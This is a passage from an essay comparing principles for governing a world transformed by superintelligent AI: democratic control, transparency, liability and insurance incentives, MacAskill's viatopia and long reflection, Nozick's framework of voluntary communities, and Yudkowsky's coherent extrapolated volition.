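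A ban on all irreversible decisions would go too far, though. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can never take them back, but trying to keep them private doesn't always work either. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta restricted LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and that they leaked a week later. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a five-year delay holds up a cure, the patients who die in the meantime suffer a greater loss than people who are denied a vote on the decision.

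A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could forbid any majority from removing the means for a later majority to replace the government. For other hard-to-reverse decisions, a constitution could require a larger majority or a second vote after a few years.

### If AI could predict what people want

Some people think democracy is a stopgap. They argue that a superintelligence able to track every neuron in every brain would know far more about what people want than any ballot could reveal, so elections would only add noise. Isaac Asimov imagined a milder version in his story *Franchise* (1955), where a computer called Multivac interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country.

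Revel and Pénigaud use Asimov's story to ask why a sufficiently advanced AI should not replace voting. They point out that anyone can see that counting votes treats people equally, but nobody can confirm that an opaque model gave each person's words the same weight. Citizens can also demand reasons from an official and hold her to them, while a language model will produce plausible reasons for almost anything. Finally, if people believe a system is superintelligent, none of them will feel qualified to contradict it, so they will be deferring to it rather than giving consent they could withdraw.

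The objections about opacity and unreliable reasons depend partly on the faults of current models, which engineers may fix, but the objection about deference gets stronger as AI improves.

Revel and Pénigaud also think that there is no existing collective will to discover, only better and worse ways of representing one. This would be true even if AI could read minds perfectly. Suppose it knows that 51 people in a village mildly prefer a new road, and that 49 desperately want to keep the wood in its path. It still has to choose whether to count everyone's preference equally or give more weight to stronger ones. Knowing the preferences doesn't settle that choice, and the villagers might reasonably want to make it themselves. Some might also change their minds after talking to their neighbours.

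People who care only about results could accept all of this and still want AI to choose the policies. But even they would need a way to find out whether the AI was serving them well, and to remove it if it wasn't. Elections might stay useful to them for removing a bad ruler long after elections had stopped being a good way to choose policies.

"Democratic governance" on its own therefore does rather badly on the four tests. Some decent societies would not accept it, which is why Rawls left it off his list of human rights. "The people affected should have a say" would win more support. Seger and colleagues note that even some authoritarian settings have begun to use citizens' panels, under the less threatening name of deliberative governance. But a government could satisfy that wording by holding a panel and ignoring it. A ban on abolishing future elections would exclude much more, but it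 would lose the support of governments that don't hold free elections now.

Democratic governance is compatible with most other principles, but it can conflict with transparency, because voters may choose secrecy and the secret ballot depends on it. Under superintelligence, democracy would be easier to defend on the grounds that people are owed a say than on the grounds that they decide well.

### Openness about models, companies and decisions

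A company can be transparent about a model by publishing its weights, training data or safety test results. It can be transparent about itself, such as who its customers are and how they use its products. Or it can be transparent about a decision, such as why it released a model in March when its safety team had asked for another two months.

Being open in one of these ways does not guarantee the others. Many companies now publish weights, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data. Outsiders with the right hardware can run these models but cannot tell exactly what they were trained on.

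The most detailed measurement of openness is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using their models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

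Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the assessment. The researchers changed the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop.

Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. The index also measures openness about models and their use better than openness about decisions, so a company could score well without explaining why it overruled its safety team.

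### What openness can cost

Some secrecy protects people. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, and in testing the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Publishing the model's weights would let criminals use it to look for similar flaws. Even Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open AI, would have good reason to keep the flaws private until it had fixed them. OpenAI could still be transparent about access by publishing its criteria for approving customers.

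Openness can also conflict with privacy. A company that published all its training data might expose people who never agreed to be in it. Logs of how people use a chatbot are even more sensitive, because users ask about their illnesses and marriages. Publishing only summary statistics, such as the share of conversations about health, avoids most of this problem but gives researchers less information.

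Companies most often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. xAI has sued to block a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. It argues that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. A rival could learn something from a detailed list of sources. But IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, though, and may have less to lose than a company racing to build the most capable model.

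People accept transparency more readily than almost any other principle, and it was the most common heading in both large counts of AI guidelines. But it rules out nothing unless it specifies what a company must reveal, to whom and when. For example, it could require a company to show an independent inspector its full test results before a release, and to publish its reasons for going ahead. This would reduce conflicts with security and trade secrets, because the inspector could keep the details confidential.

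A superintelligent model would be harder to make transparent, because people could publish every number in such a model without anyone understanding how it works. Jordan Fisher suggests that legislatures and courts use their own AI to keep up with oversight, but people would then have to trust that AI. Openness about human decisions should stay useful for longer than openness about models, provided humans still make those decisions.

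Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If they are right, praising transparency will not change much until companies lose something by being secretive.

### Making a firm pay for harm

Incentives are aligned when the person making a decision gains if it helps others and loses if it harms them, which is hard to arrange.

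Suppose a firm can earn an extra $10 million by releasing a model early, and nobody else gains from the earlier date. If early release carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $5,000 million in harm, the expected cost to society is $50 million. Society would be better off on average if the firm waited, but the firm will compare its $10 million only with what it expects to have to pay.

| Who pays if the harm happens | Most the firm would pay | Firm's expected loss | What the firm does |
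|---|---|---|---|
| The firm bears 2% of the harm | $100 million | $1 million | Releases early |
| The firm bears 20% of the harm | $1,000 million | $10 million | Is indifferent |
| The firm is liable for all of it but owns only $500 million | $500 million | $5 million | Releases early |

The last row is the most troubling because liability alone cannot deter the firm. A court could order it to pay for all the harm, but it would go bankrupt after the first $500 million. Its expected loss therefore cannot exceed $5 million, which is half of what it gains.

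Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that people disregard any liability beyond what they own. The paper applies this to young companies that sell legal help from AI, which often have little money and limit their liability by contract. Large companies can have the same problem if the harm is large enough, as with a pandemic, whose damage no AI company could pay for.

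One remedy is to make the firm buy insurance. An insurer that knew the risk and had to cover the full $5,000 million would charge at least $50 million, so the firm would wait. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the government has to make the insurance compulsory, because a firm has no reason to insure itself against debts it will never have to pay. Some evidence that this works comes from Texas, which made oil and gas producers carry cover for environmental damage. The economist Judson Boomhower found that groundwater pollution fell, and that the producers that left the industry were mostly small and were more likely than the others to have poor environmental records.

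Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a version of this for AI, modeled on nuclear power. Developers would be liable for catastrophes and near misses even if they had not been careless, but only up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. In the example, a limit of $1,000 million would leave the firm indifferent about whether to release early, and a lower limit would leave it better off doing so. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, but does not see insurance as a substitute for regulation.

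Insurance cannot compensate anyone for a disaster that kills everyone, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents linked to uninsurable risks. If the firm in the example had a 10 per cent chance of causing such an accident, and a court would order it to pay $500 million, its expected loss would rise to $50 million even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

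*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that Weil's proposal might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process and would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. It proposes instead that the government insure developers and charge each one a fee based on its risk. A government could not pay out after human extinction either, but the fee would already have given developers a reason to be careful.

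### Whose interests count

The example treats society as one party, but somebody has to decide whose losses count. A company can share the incentives of its shareholders, its customers or its government and still harm everyone else. In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest. Perhaps this is because a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, a power that a teenager using a free chatbot lacks.

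In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes how the mismatch could become worse. Owners of wealth have historically needed ordinary people as workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to fund schools and tolerate elections. If AI and robots did all that work, he argues, elites would have no reason to support a basic income or keep democratic institutions. He also describes how the leading AI companies might merge with their states' security services. The companies' incentives would then closely match the government's, which could make life worse for citizens. Carvalho presents this as an extreme scenario, not a forecast, but it shows that a principle of "aligned incentives" needs to specify whose interests the incentives should serve.

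### Would competition and taxes on harm be enough?

Some people believe that good incentives would make most other principles unnecessary. They would ensure that several superintelligent systems compete, so that nobody has a monopoly, tax every harm to third parties at its full cost, and then let people trade. They expect a good future to emerge from what people choose to make and buy, without humanity having to agree on one.

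The proposed tax is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. In the example, a $50 million charge due before an early release would outweigh the firm's $10 million gain, even though the firm could never pay for the resulting harm.

Supporters rely on a well-known result in economics. If markets are fully competitive and no harm goes unpriced, trade leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. But an outcome can still count as efficient if one person owns all the AI and eight billion people live in poverty, because any help for them at the owner's expense would make the owner worse off.

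A second, more encouraging result is that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes enough wealth. Supporters generally accept this and add redistribution to their proposal. But then people have to agree on how much to redistribute, which the three readers of "shared fairly" could not do.

The tax office would also have to know the risk, and nobody has good statistics on disasters that have never happened. If it put the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, it would charge $5 million and the firm would release early.

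Competition can also reward haste without benefiting society as a whole, because some of the $10 million might come from customers the firm takes from a slower rival. Competition may not last, either. Carvalho expects AI to favour a few giant companies, because they can sell worldwide and nearly every industry will depend on what they sell. He therefore regards competition policy as a critical tool. A government would have to be strong enough to break up and tax those companies, and willing to do so even after they had become its most powerful supporters.

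Even so, the basic idea has wide appeal. An egalitarian and a believer in markets could both accept that a company should not profit from harm that it leaves others to pay for. If the principle includes a figure, it rules out a lot, including the early release in the example. It is in some tension with transparency, because a firm that pays for every harm it is known to have caused has a reason not to look for evidence of harm. Fines work on people and companies that want money, so they may have no effect on a superintelligent system that pursues some other goal.

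### When the three principles conflict

Suppose the firm's model designs medicines, and patients' groups want it as soon as possible. The government holds a referendum, and 60 per cent vote for immediate release. The firm has to buy full insurance. Its insurer has tested the model, estimates a 1 per cent chance that it will cause $5 billion in harm, and asks for a premium of $50 million, so the firm would rather wait. Voters suspect the insurer is too cautious and demand to see the tests. But the tests include the instructions that got the model to design a nerve agent, and publishing them would make the harm more likely.

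Each side can appeal to one of the principles. The voters can cite democratic governance, the journalists who want the tests can cite transparency, and the firm can say it is responding to the incentives the public wanted it to have. An unranked list of the three principles would not help anyone decide.

As a compromise, an elected committee could read the tests in private, vote in public, and explain as much of its reasoning as is safe. If it agreed with the voters, the state would pay the premium. This would probably satisfy someone who values democracy for its results, since the committee would know more than the voters did. But if the committee blocked the release, someone who thinks people are owed a say would be less happy, because a dozen politicians would have overruled 60 per cent of voters on evidence the voters were not allowed to see.

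## The view that people should agree on conditions, not on a destination

Some philosophers think we should seek agreement on conditions, such as a low risk of catastrophe or the freedom to leave a community, because people with very different hopes could want the same conditions. They don't think people should be asked to agree on what humanity should do with the next thousand years. Such agreement is unlikely, since people disagree even about the release of a single medicine.

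This view has two versions, which sound similar because both favour openness and variety. William MacAskill wants society to reach a waystation, a state from which it could work out where to go next. The American philosopher Robert Nozick wanted permanent rules under which people who never agree on what makes a good life could live side by side.

### Viatopia

MacAskill calls his waystation viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". A society that reached it would be heading for a near-best future, even if it didn't yet know what that future was. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but can tell that climbing to higher ground would help.

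He rejects the idea of choosing an ideal society and trying to build it directly, because people have always been bad at choosing one. Many of the utopias philosophers have described since Plato's *Republic* now look dreadful, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. He cites Aristotle, among others, who devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery.

He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism and Karl Popper earlier defended as piecemeal reform. MacAskill thinks this works well in ordinary times. But superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and he thinks a reformer without any larger aim could not rank them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the example of AI that could soon end most disease. A reformer might want it as fast as possible, while a viatopian would accept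 a slower pace to lower the risk of a permanent dictatorship. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that AI killing everyone would be an urgent problem too, so a reformer might also slow down. MacAskill answered that a protopian still could not tell which problem matters more. This is a little unfair to reformers, who routinely rank problems by deaths and costs, though such rankings tend to leave out harms that would begin a century from now.

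He defines viatopia more exactly in a footnote to the version he posted on the EA Forum, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60 per cent chance of the first and a 40 per cent chance of the second has an expected value of 60, so it counts as a viatopia. A society that is certain to end up with exactly 50 also counts.

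Most people would find one of these societies reckless and the other disappointing. For people who doubt that anyone can measure value this way, MacAskill offers a different definition: a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This definition excludes both societies and would probably be easier to agree on.

### Societal primary goods

MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods to describe a viatopia without describing its destination. Primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. Rawls hoped that people could agree on fair shares of these goods without agreeing on how to live.

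MacAskill's societal primary goods are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. He suggests five, plus five conditions that would help a society steer, and calls the whole list provisional. But for almost any item on it, someone could plausibly have a reason to reject it.

| What MacAskill proposes | Who might object |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | A religious order that thinks wealth corrupts |
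| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | A village that wants to live without machines |
| The ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition | A government that expects to win |
| The ability to gain from trade | People who think too many things are already for sale |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | Almost nobody, until they hear what it costs in freedom |
| Keeping many futures possible | A believer who already knows which future is right |
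| Helping people reflect on their values | Parents who fear their children will lose their faith |
| Debates in which better arguments win over time | Anyone who disputes what makes an argument better |
| Decisions that give people as much as possible of what they value | People who think many common desires are wicked |
| Enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this | Groups that start out poor or powerless |

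Rawls faced a similar objection. In 1973 the philosopher Adina Schwartz argued that his primary goods favour some lives over others, since a person who wants to live simply has little use for more wealth. Rawls answered that nobody has to accept more of a primary good than they want. This answer works less well for societies than for individuals. A monk can give his money away, but the village without machines can't decline its country's technological capability. Drones will still fly over it, and cheap food will still ruin its farmers.

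Commenters on the EA Forum version raised other difficulties. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with the lost travellers is a fair answer for the more modest items, since nobody needs a theory of the good life to see that a nuclear war would make a good life harder to reach. But it is a poor answer for the item about better arguments, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, as Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, pointed out. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everybody to accept. A more modest condition, that nobody can silence an argument, would attract more support, but it wouldn't guarantee that the better argument wins.

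### Who holds power in the meantime

Mathers also noticed that the list did not mention concentrated power or wealth. MacAskill has since made the spread of power central to his account. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone designing a viatopia has to decide how widely to distribute power, which beings should have it (AI systems and future generations included), when to make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets. He cares more about these questions than about his current answers.

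His firmest answer is that power should be spread widely. Some people who worry about extinction disagree, because if many groups could build a bioweapon, perhaps only a single strong authority could stop them all. MacAskill calls this "not an insane view", but he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong values, and that people who fight their way to absolute power, as Stalin and Mao did, are worse than average. A ruler without equals also stops hearing criticism, and so has less chance of improving. In *Beyond existential risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue more generally that survival is not enough, because bad values and institutions can also become permanent.

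This is also why he would prefer that several democracies build superintelligence together rather than the United States alone. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he considers it unlikely that even five countries would all turn authoritarian. If each had a one-in-five chance and the risks were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. But the risks wouldn't be independent, because the governments would share the same AI and face many of the same temptations. In *How to make the future better*, he adds some smaller safeguards, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and giving citizens superintelligent advisers.

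Wiblin compared this to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill liked the comparison. In 1787 a few dozen men spent a summer designing the United States, and they mostly agreed on procedures that later generations could amend. But they barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, who had no delegates at the convention. A convention on AI could easily protect a similar injustice against people who aren't represented.

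### The long reflection

Viatopia grew out of an older and more specific proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, called the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divided humanity's future into three stages. People would first reduce the risk of extinction and keep it low, then take their time to work out what is worth doing, and only then act on their conclusions.

MacAskill described the middle stage in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years before anyone settled the stars, and in another interview he suggested a million years. AI systems could supply arguments and even new experiences, but people would judge for themselves what is right. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find the moral truth and act on it, although he had some sympathy for the idea that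 a moral truth exists.

He now thinks the reflection might not need to last long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. The long reflection is therefore only one form viatopia could take. Most published criticism is about the long reflection, but much of it applies to any waystation.

### Keeping options open by closing some

Felix Stocker doubts that anyone could make the world safe first and take the big decisions afterwards. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, he points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The decision to create either would be among the largest and least reversible in history, and the reflection was supposed to consider such decisions. People who enhanced their own minds to reflect better would have the same problem, because whether to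 alter human nature is one of the things they would need to reflect on. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, suggests that it may therefore make no sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

The economist Robin Hanson went further in 2021 in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that irreversible change is normal. Millions of small choices add up within a few decades to something that nobody could afford to undo, as when people bought cars one by one until cities depended on them. A government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war.

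Ord wants much less than that, only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson is right that such rules would not stop cities from changing, but a viatopian could accept that and try to keep open only the most important choices, such as who commands automated armies and who may claim other star systems.

That reply makes the proposal more practical but less neutral, because someone has to say which choices are most important. A person who cares above all about dying languages or vanishing species would draw up a different list. Lukas Gloor, whose article MichaelA also quotes, raises another doubt. He thinks the worst futures are already unlikely if wise and careful people end up in control. The danger is that such people never get control, and in that case a plan to leave the decision to them doesn't help.

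### Deciding when the reflection is over

If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going indefinitely. Hanson thinks many people who grew up in such a static world would come to see it as ideal. Stocker wonders why a civilisation able to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

He also sees the opposite danger, that a group might break the agreement because it would gain so much by settling the galaxy first. Others who suspected this would then have a reason to go first themselves. Even a small risk becomes large over such a period. If each century carried a 1 per cent chance of somebody breaking the agreement, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be only about 37 per cent.

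MacAskill would address both problems by proceeding in short steps, so that nobody has to decide in advance how much reflection is enough. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he imagines the country that leads in AI pausing development for a month. Its leaders could then extend or end the pause, with better information and better AI advice than anyone has now. A global convention could likewise spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year.

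The same essay contains a good reason to worry about this plan. MacAskill describes how a world government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure another twenty, then forty, until nobody could remove it. One commenter, Jacob Watts, thought the ever longer constitutions looked like the same thing. The rule for renewing a pause affects this risk. If a pause ends unless people vote to extend it, its supporters cannot prolong it by vetoing its end, but an impatient minority may be able to block the extension. If it continues until people vote to end it, Hanson's problem returns.

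Another option is to never end the reflection. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) describes a proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt for careful reflection at every step, with no grand answer at the end. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly suggested viatopia "all the way down". Nobody would need to declare the reflection over, but viatopia would then be the destination rather than a stage on the way to one.

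### What waiting costs

Delay is hardest on the people who live through it. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat the living as pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. MacAskill usually replies that even a million years is very little, because stars may keep burning for a hundred trillion years, a hundred million times as long. But this will comfort only someone who adds up well-being across all future generations, and a woman with cancer has no reason to judge the delay that way.

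His better reply is that humanity could fix poverty and other present evils before the long reflection begins. She would get her treatment, and only projects such as settling the stars would have to wait. But that reply does not justify pausing AI development now, which might delay the treatment itself. The pause needs a separate defence, based mainly on the risk that AI will go badly wrong.

Waiting could also make people's values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer suggested to MacAskill that the end of slavery and the rise of feminism might have been lucky accidents, which another thousand years could reverse. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not generally a random walk. If he is right, free debate should tend to keep those gains, though debate might not if a government controls what people hear.

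### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Henry Ford, and argued that no one kind of life would be best for all of them. Some goods also exclude each other. For example, nobody can have both a hermit's solitude and the company of a large household. Nozick also thought people were too complicated for anyone to design an ideal community in advance, so it was better to let them try many communities and leave the ones they dislike.

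He used a thought experiment to explain how this would work. Suppose you can imagine any world into existence and live in it, but everyone in your world has the same power. You imagine a kingdom with a thousand devoted servants. The servants then imagine the same kingdom without you and move there. The only worlds that last are those whose members cannot imagine a better one that others would also choose to stay in.

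In a lasting world, people will want you there if you add at least as much as you take. Suppose a doctor's presence is worth $200,000 a year to any of several similar villages. A village that offers her $50,000 will lose her to one that offers $100,000, and the bidding should continue until she gets close to $200,000. This competition keeps villages from exploiting her for long, and she can't exploit them by charging more than $200,000, because they would be better off without her.

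Nozick knew that the real world differs from this imagined one. Moving is expensive, communities attack each other, and some try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. His practical proposal was therefore a rough copy of the imagined world. Anyone may try to found a community, and nobody has to join or stay in one. A community may have rules that he would never have allowed a state to impose, such as shared property or a ban on alcohol, because its members chose to live there.

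The central authority has a limited role. It protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, settles disputes between communities and defends the right to leave. It is not allowed to favour one way of life or to tax the rich to help the poor.

The framework works badly for people no community wants. A man with a severe disability gains little from a right to leave if every village he applies to expects him to cost more than he contributes. He has to hope for charity, whereas the doctor can get better terms by making villages compete for him.

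Nozick's framework would apply to everyone, but he did not expect everyone to accept it. A "missionary" utopian, who wants to persuade the world to live one way, can accept it, and so can someone who only wants her ideal community to exist somewhere. An "imperialistic" utopian, who wants to force everyone to live one way, has to reject it.

### "Archipelago" and the patchwork quilt

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea more vividly in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up one where only wholesome films are legal, and feminists set up others. A central body called UniGov prevents wars and deals with harms that cross borders, such as pollution. It also lets each island decide how much outside media to admit.

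UniGov does more than Nozick's central authority. It runs a capital that accepts anyone, which would at least give the man with the disability somewhere to go. It may also tax people who use an island's expensive schools and then leave before paying for the next generation's schooling.

Arrangements like this are popular among people who write about the long-term future of AI. Ramsahoye reviewed the writing of four overlapping movements, including effective altruism and AI alignment, and concluded that Nozick's idea is arguably the closest thing they have to a consensus. Most of the visions in *Mapping Positive Visions* came from much the same circles, so the idea's popularity there is weak evidence of what anyone else would accept.

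Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues reach a similar position from a different starting point in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025). They argue that much work on AI alignment assumes that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They call this assumption the axiom of rational convergence and consider it doubtful and unnecessary. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which the patches keep their own patterns and social norms are the stitches that hold them together. In their view, progress consists of adding patches and mending seams, which doesn't require anyone to discover the pattern the whole quilt ought to have.

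They conclude that AI systems should adapt to their setting. A chatbot might joke about religion on a comedy site, but not when a parish uses it. They also conclude that communities should be able to adjust a system's behaviour, designers should keep revising it, and many overlapping bodies should have authority over it.

Part of their case holds even if they are wrong about convergence. A patchwork society would leave people free to come to agree, whereas a single ethics built into every AI system would force many of them to live by other people's values if they didn't. MacAskill doesn't count on convergence either. He told 80,000 Hours that after reflection large parts of humanity might agree, or all eight billion people might still differ, and he puts more hope in compromise.

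But a patchwork of communities could include one that keeps slaves. If good norms are simply the ones that keep the peace between communities, neighbours who do not mind the slavery have no reason to interfere. Nozick and Alexander have a clearer answer, which is that the slaves have a right to leave and someone has to enforce it.

### A girl in a closed community

Suppose Hannah is 14 and belongs to a religious community of 3,000 people. The community has no internet, ends schooling at 14, and shuns anyone who leaves. Her parents chose this life as adults, but she was born into it. Officially, she is free to leave at any time.

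To use that right, she has to know that other places exist and believe she could live in one. She also needs money, skills that strangers will pay for, and the courage to lose her whole family. An AI tutor, for example, could make leaving easier by answering any question she asks, or harder if her parents chose one that steered her away from every doubt. MacAskill worries that people devoted to a faith or ideology will use future technology to shut out other views, or even alter their own minds so they never consider those views.

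In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three teenagers involved had testified about her own wishes. He noted that one of the others might want to become a pianist or an astronaut.

Nozick saw the difficulty but did not resolve it. He wrote that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives, and that a strict community might think it vital to hide from them that a sexually free community exists a hundred miles away. Alexander proposed that UniGov have an office near every community, where Hannah could ask for a free ticket out. UniGov would also regulate how parents raise children and send a teacher to give every child a compulsory class on the other islands.

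Hannah's community would hate this class and would opt out if it could, as would every other community whose children most need it. UniGov's authority therefore has to cover places that never accepted it, including islands that people settled to escape such authority. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that exit rights in general have to be enforced by an authority that nobody can exit. The paper argues that this probably isn't fatal, because the state already plays that part in ordinary liberal countries. But citizens of a bad state can sometimes emigrate, which would be impossible under an authority that covered the whole world.

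That authority would not be neutral either. Its officials would decide whether the class may mention that most people who leave are lonely at first, or whether a school that teaches creationism is misleading its pupils. It would also need enough power to overrule a community with its own superintelligent systems, which would make it the most dangerous institution on Earth if the wrong people took it over. Leaving is the framework's remedy for bad government, but it would not work against this authority. People would need elections or courts instead, which would require at least some agreement on democratic governance.

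The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would rather do without such an enforcer. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues for tolerating even very illiberal communities, because he thinks a state strong enough to reform every community would be a greater threat. He counts people as free to leave even if they may lose a great deal by leaving. Susan Moller Okin had already criticized this kind of position in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She observed that girls in many traditional groups get less education than boys and marry young, so the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to.

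Kukathas is right about the danger, but his view gives Hannah no practical help. If a right to exit means being able to leave in practice, she has it only when somebody can overrule her elders. Careful design could limit the danger, for instance by separating the body that inspects schools from the one that commands police, and by giving voters regular chances to replace both.

### Temporary openness and final liberty

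MacAskill mentions Nozick's framework as one form a viatopia might take, so followers of the two philosophers could support the same institutions today, though for different reasons. A viatopian considers free movement between communities useful because the best ones should attract more people over time. If studies showed that people mostly moved to places that made them worse off, a viatopian would have a reason to restrict movement, but a follower of Nozick would not, because he thinks people have a right to make that mistake.

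The difference would show most clearly at the end of a successful reflection. Suppose that after 200 years of free debate, 95 per cent of people conclude that every newborn should receive a treatment that prevents severe depression. The other 5 per cent think the treatment removes something essential to being human and refuse it for their children. Neither a viatopian nor a follower of Nozick would object if everyone had freely agreed. If some people still refuse, however, a viatopian might decide that society has found its answer and should act on it. A follower of Nozick would protect the dissenters' communities for as long as anyone wanted to live in them, but would have to decide whether withholding the treatment wrongs the children.

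Rawls would have been wary of this agreement between viatopians and libertarians. If viatopians support liberty only until they are sure which future is best, the agreement is closer to a truce than to an overlapping consensus. Not all viatopians would abandon liberty at that point, though. MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so a viatopian can hold that a future reached by force is never near-best, however pleasant it is to live in.

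The disagreement would arise as soon as anyone drafting a common list included a right to leave one's community, because they would have to say whether a later generation may repeal that right. A viatopian would want to allow repeal, perhaps by a very large majority after long debate, but a follower of Nozick would sign only if the list ruled it out.

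## The view that disagreement can be settled by extrapolation or bargaining

A viatopian and a follower of Nozick might never agree on whether later generations may repeal the right to leave. Some people hope to settle such disagreements with a method instead of a list of principles. One method is extrapolation, in which AI works out what people would want on reflection, and many disagreements might then disappear. The other is bargaining, in which people keep their disagreements and look for a deal that gives each side most of what it wants.

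Neither method requires anyone to start by accepting a principle they dislike. But people have to trust whoever defines the extrapolation, and bargaining works only for people who have something to bargain with.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for extrapolation is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the safety of superintelligent AI. He complained that people kept suggesting "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI without asking what would happen if the principles were wrong. He argued that an AI that followed ten principles would ignore anything they left out, and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. If he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong.

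Yudkowsky wanted the AI to find out what humanity wants, in a special sense that he called "volition". For example, Fred would like a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is to have box B.

To extrapolate a person's volition, the AI would model their mind and estimate how their wishes would change if four things were different. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would think faster, and so find better ways to get what they want. They would be more like the person they wish they were, so if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would leave that desire out. They would also have "grown up farther together" with other people, because people form their views by talking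 to each other.

The AI would then look for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people strongly share them and few strongly oppose them. A strong, settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a mild, confused one among 60 per cent. A wish would also count for less if the AI was unsure it had predicted the wish correctly, or if the person as they are today would find it hard to understand.

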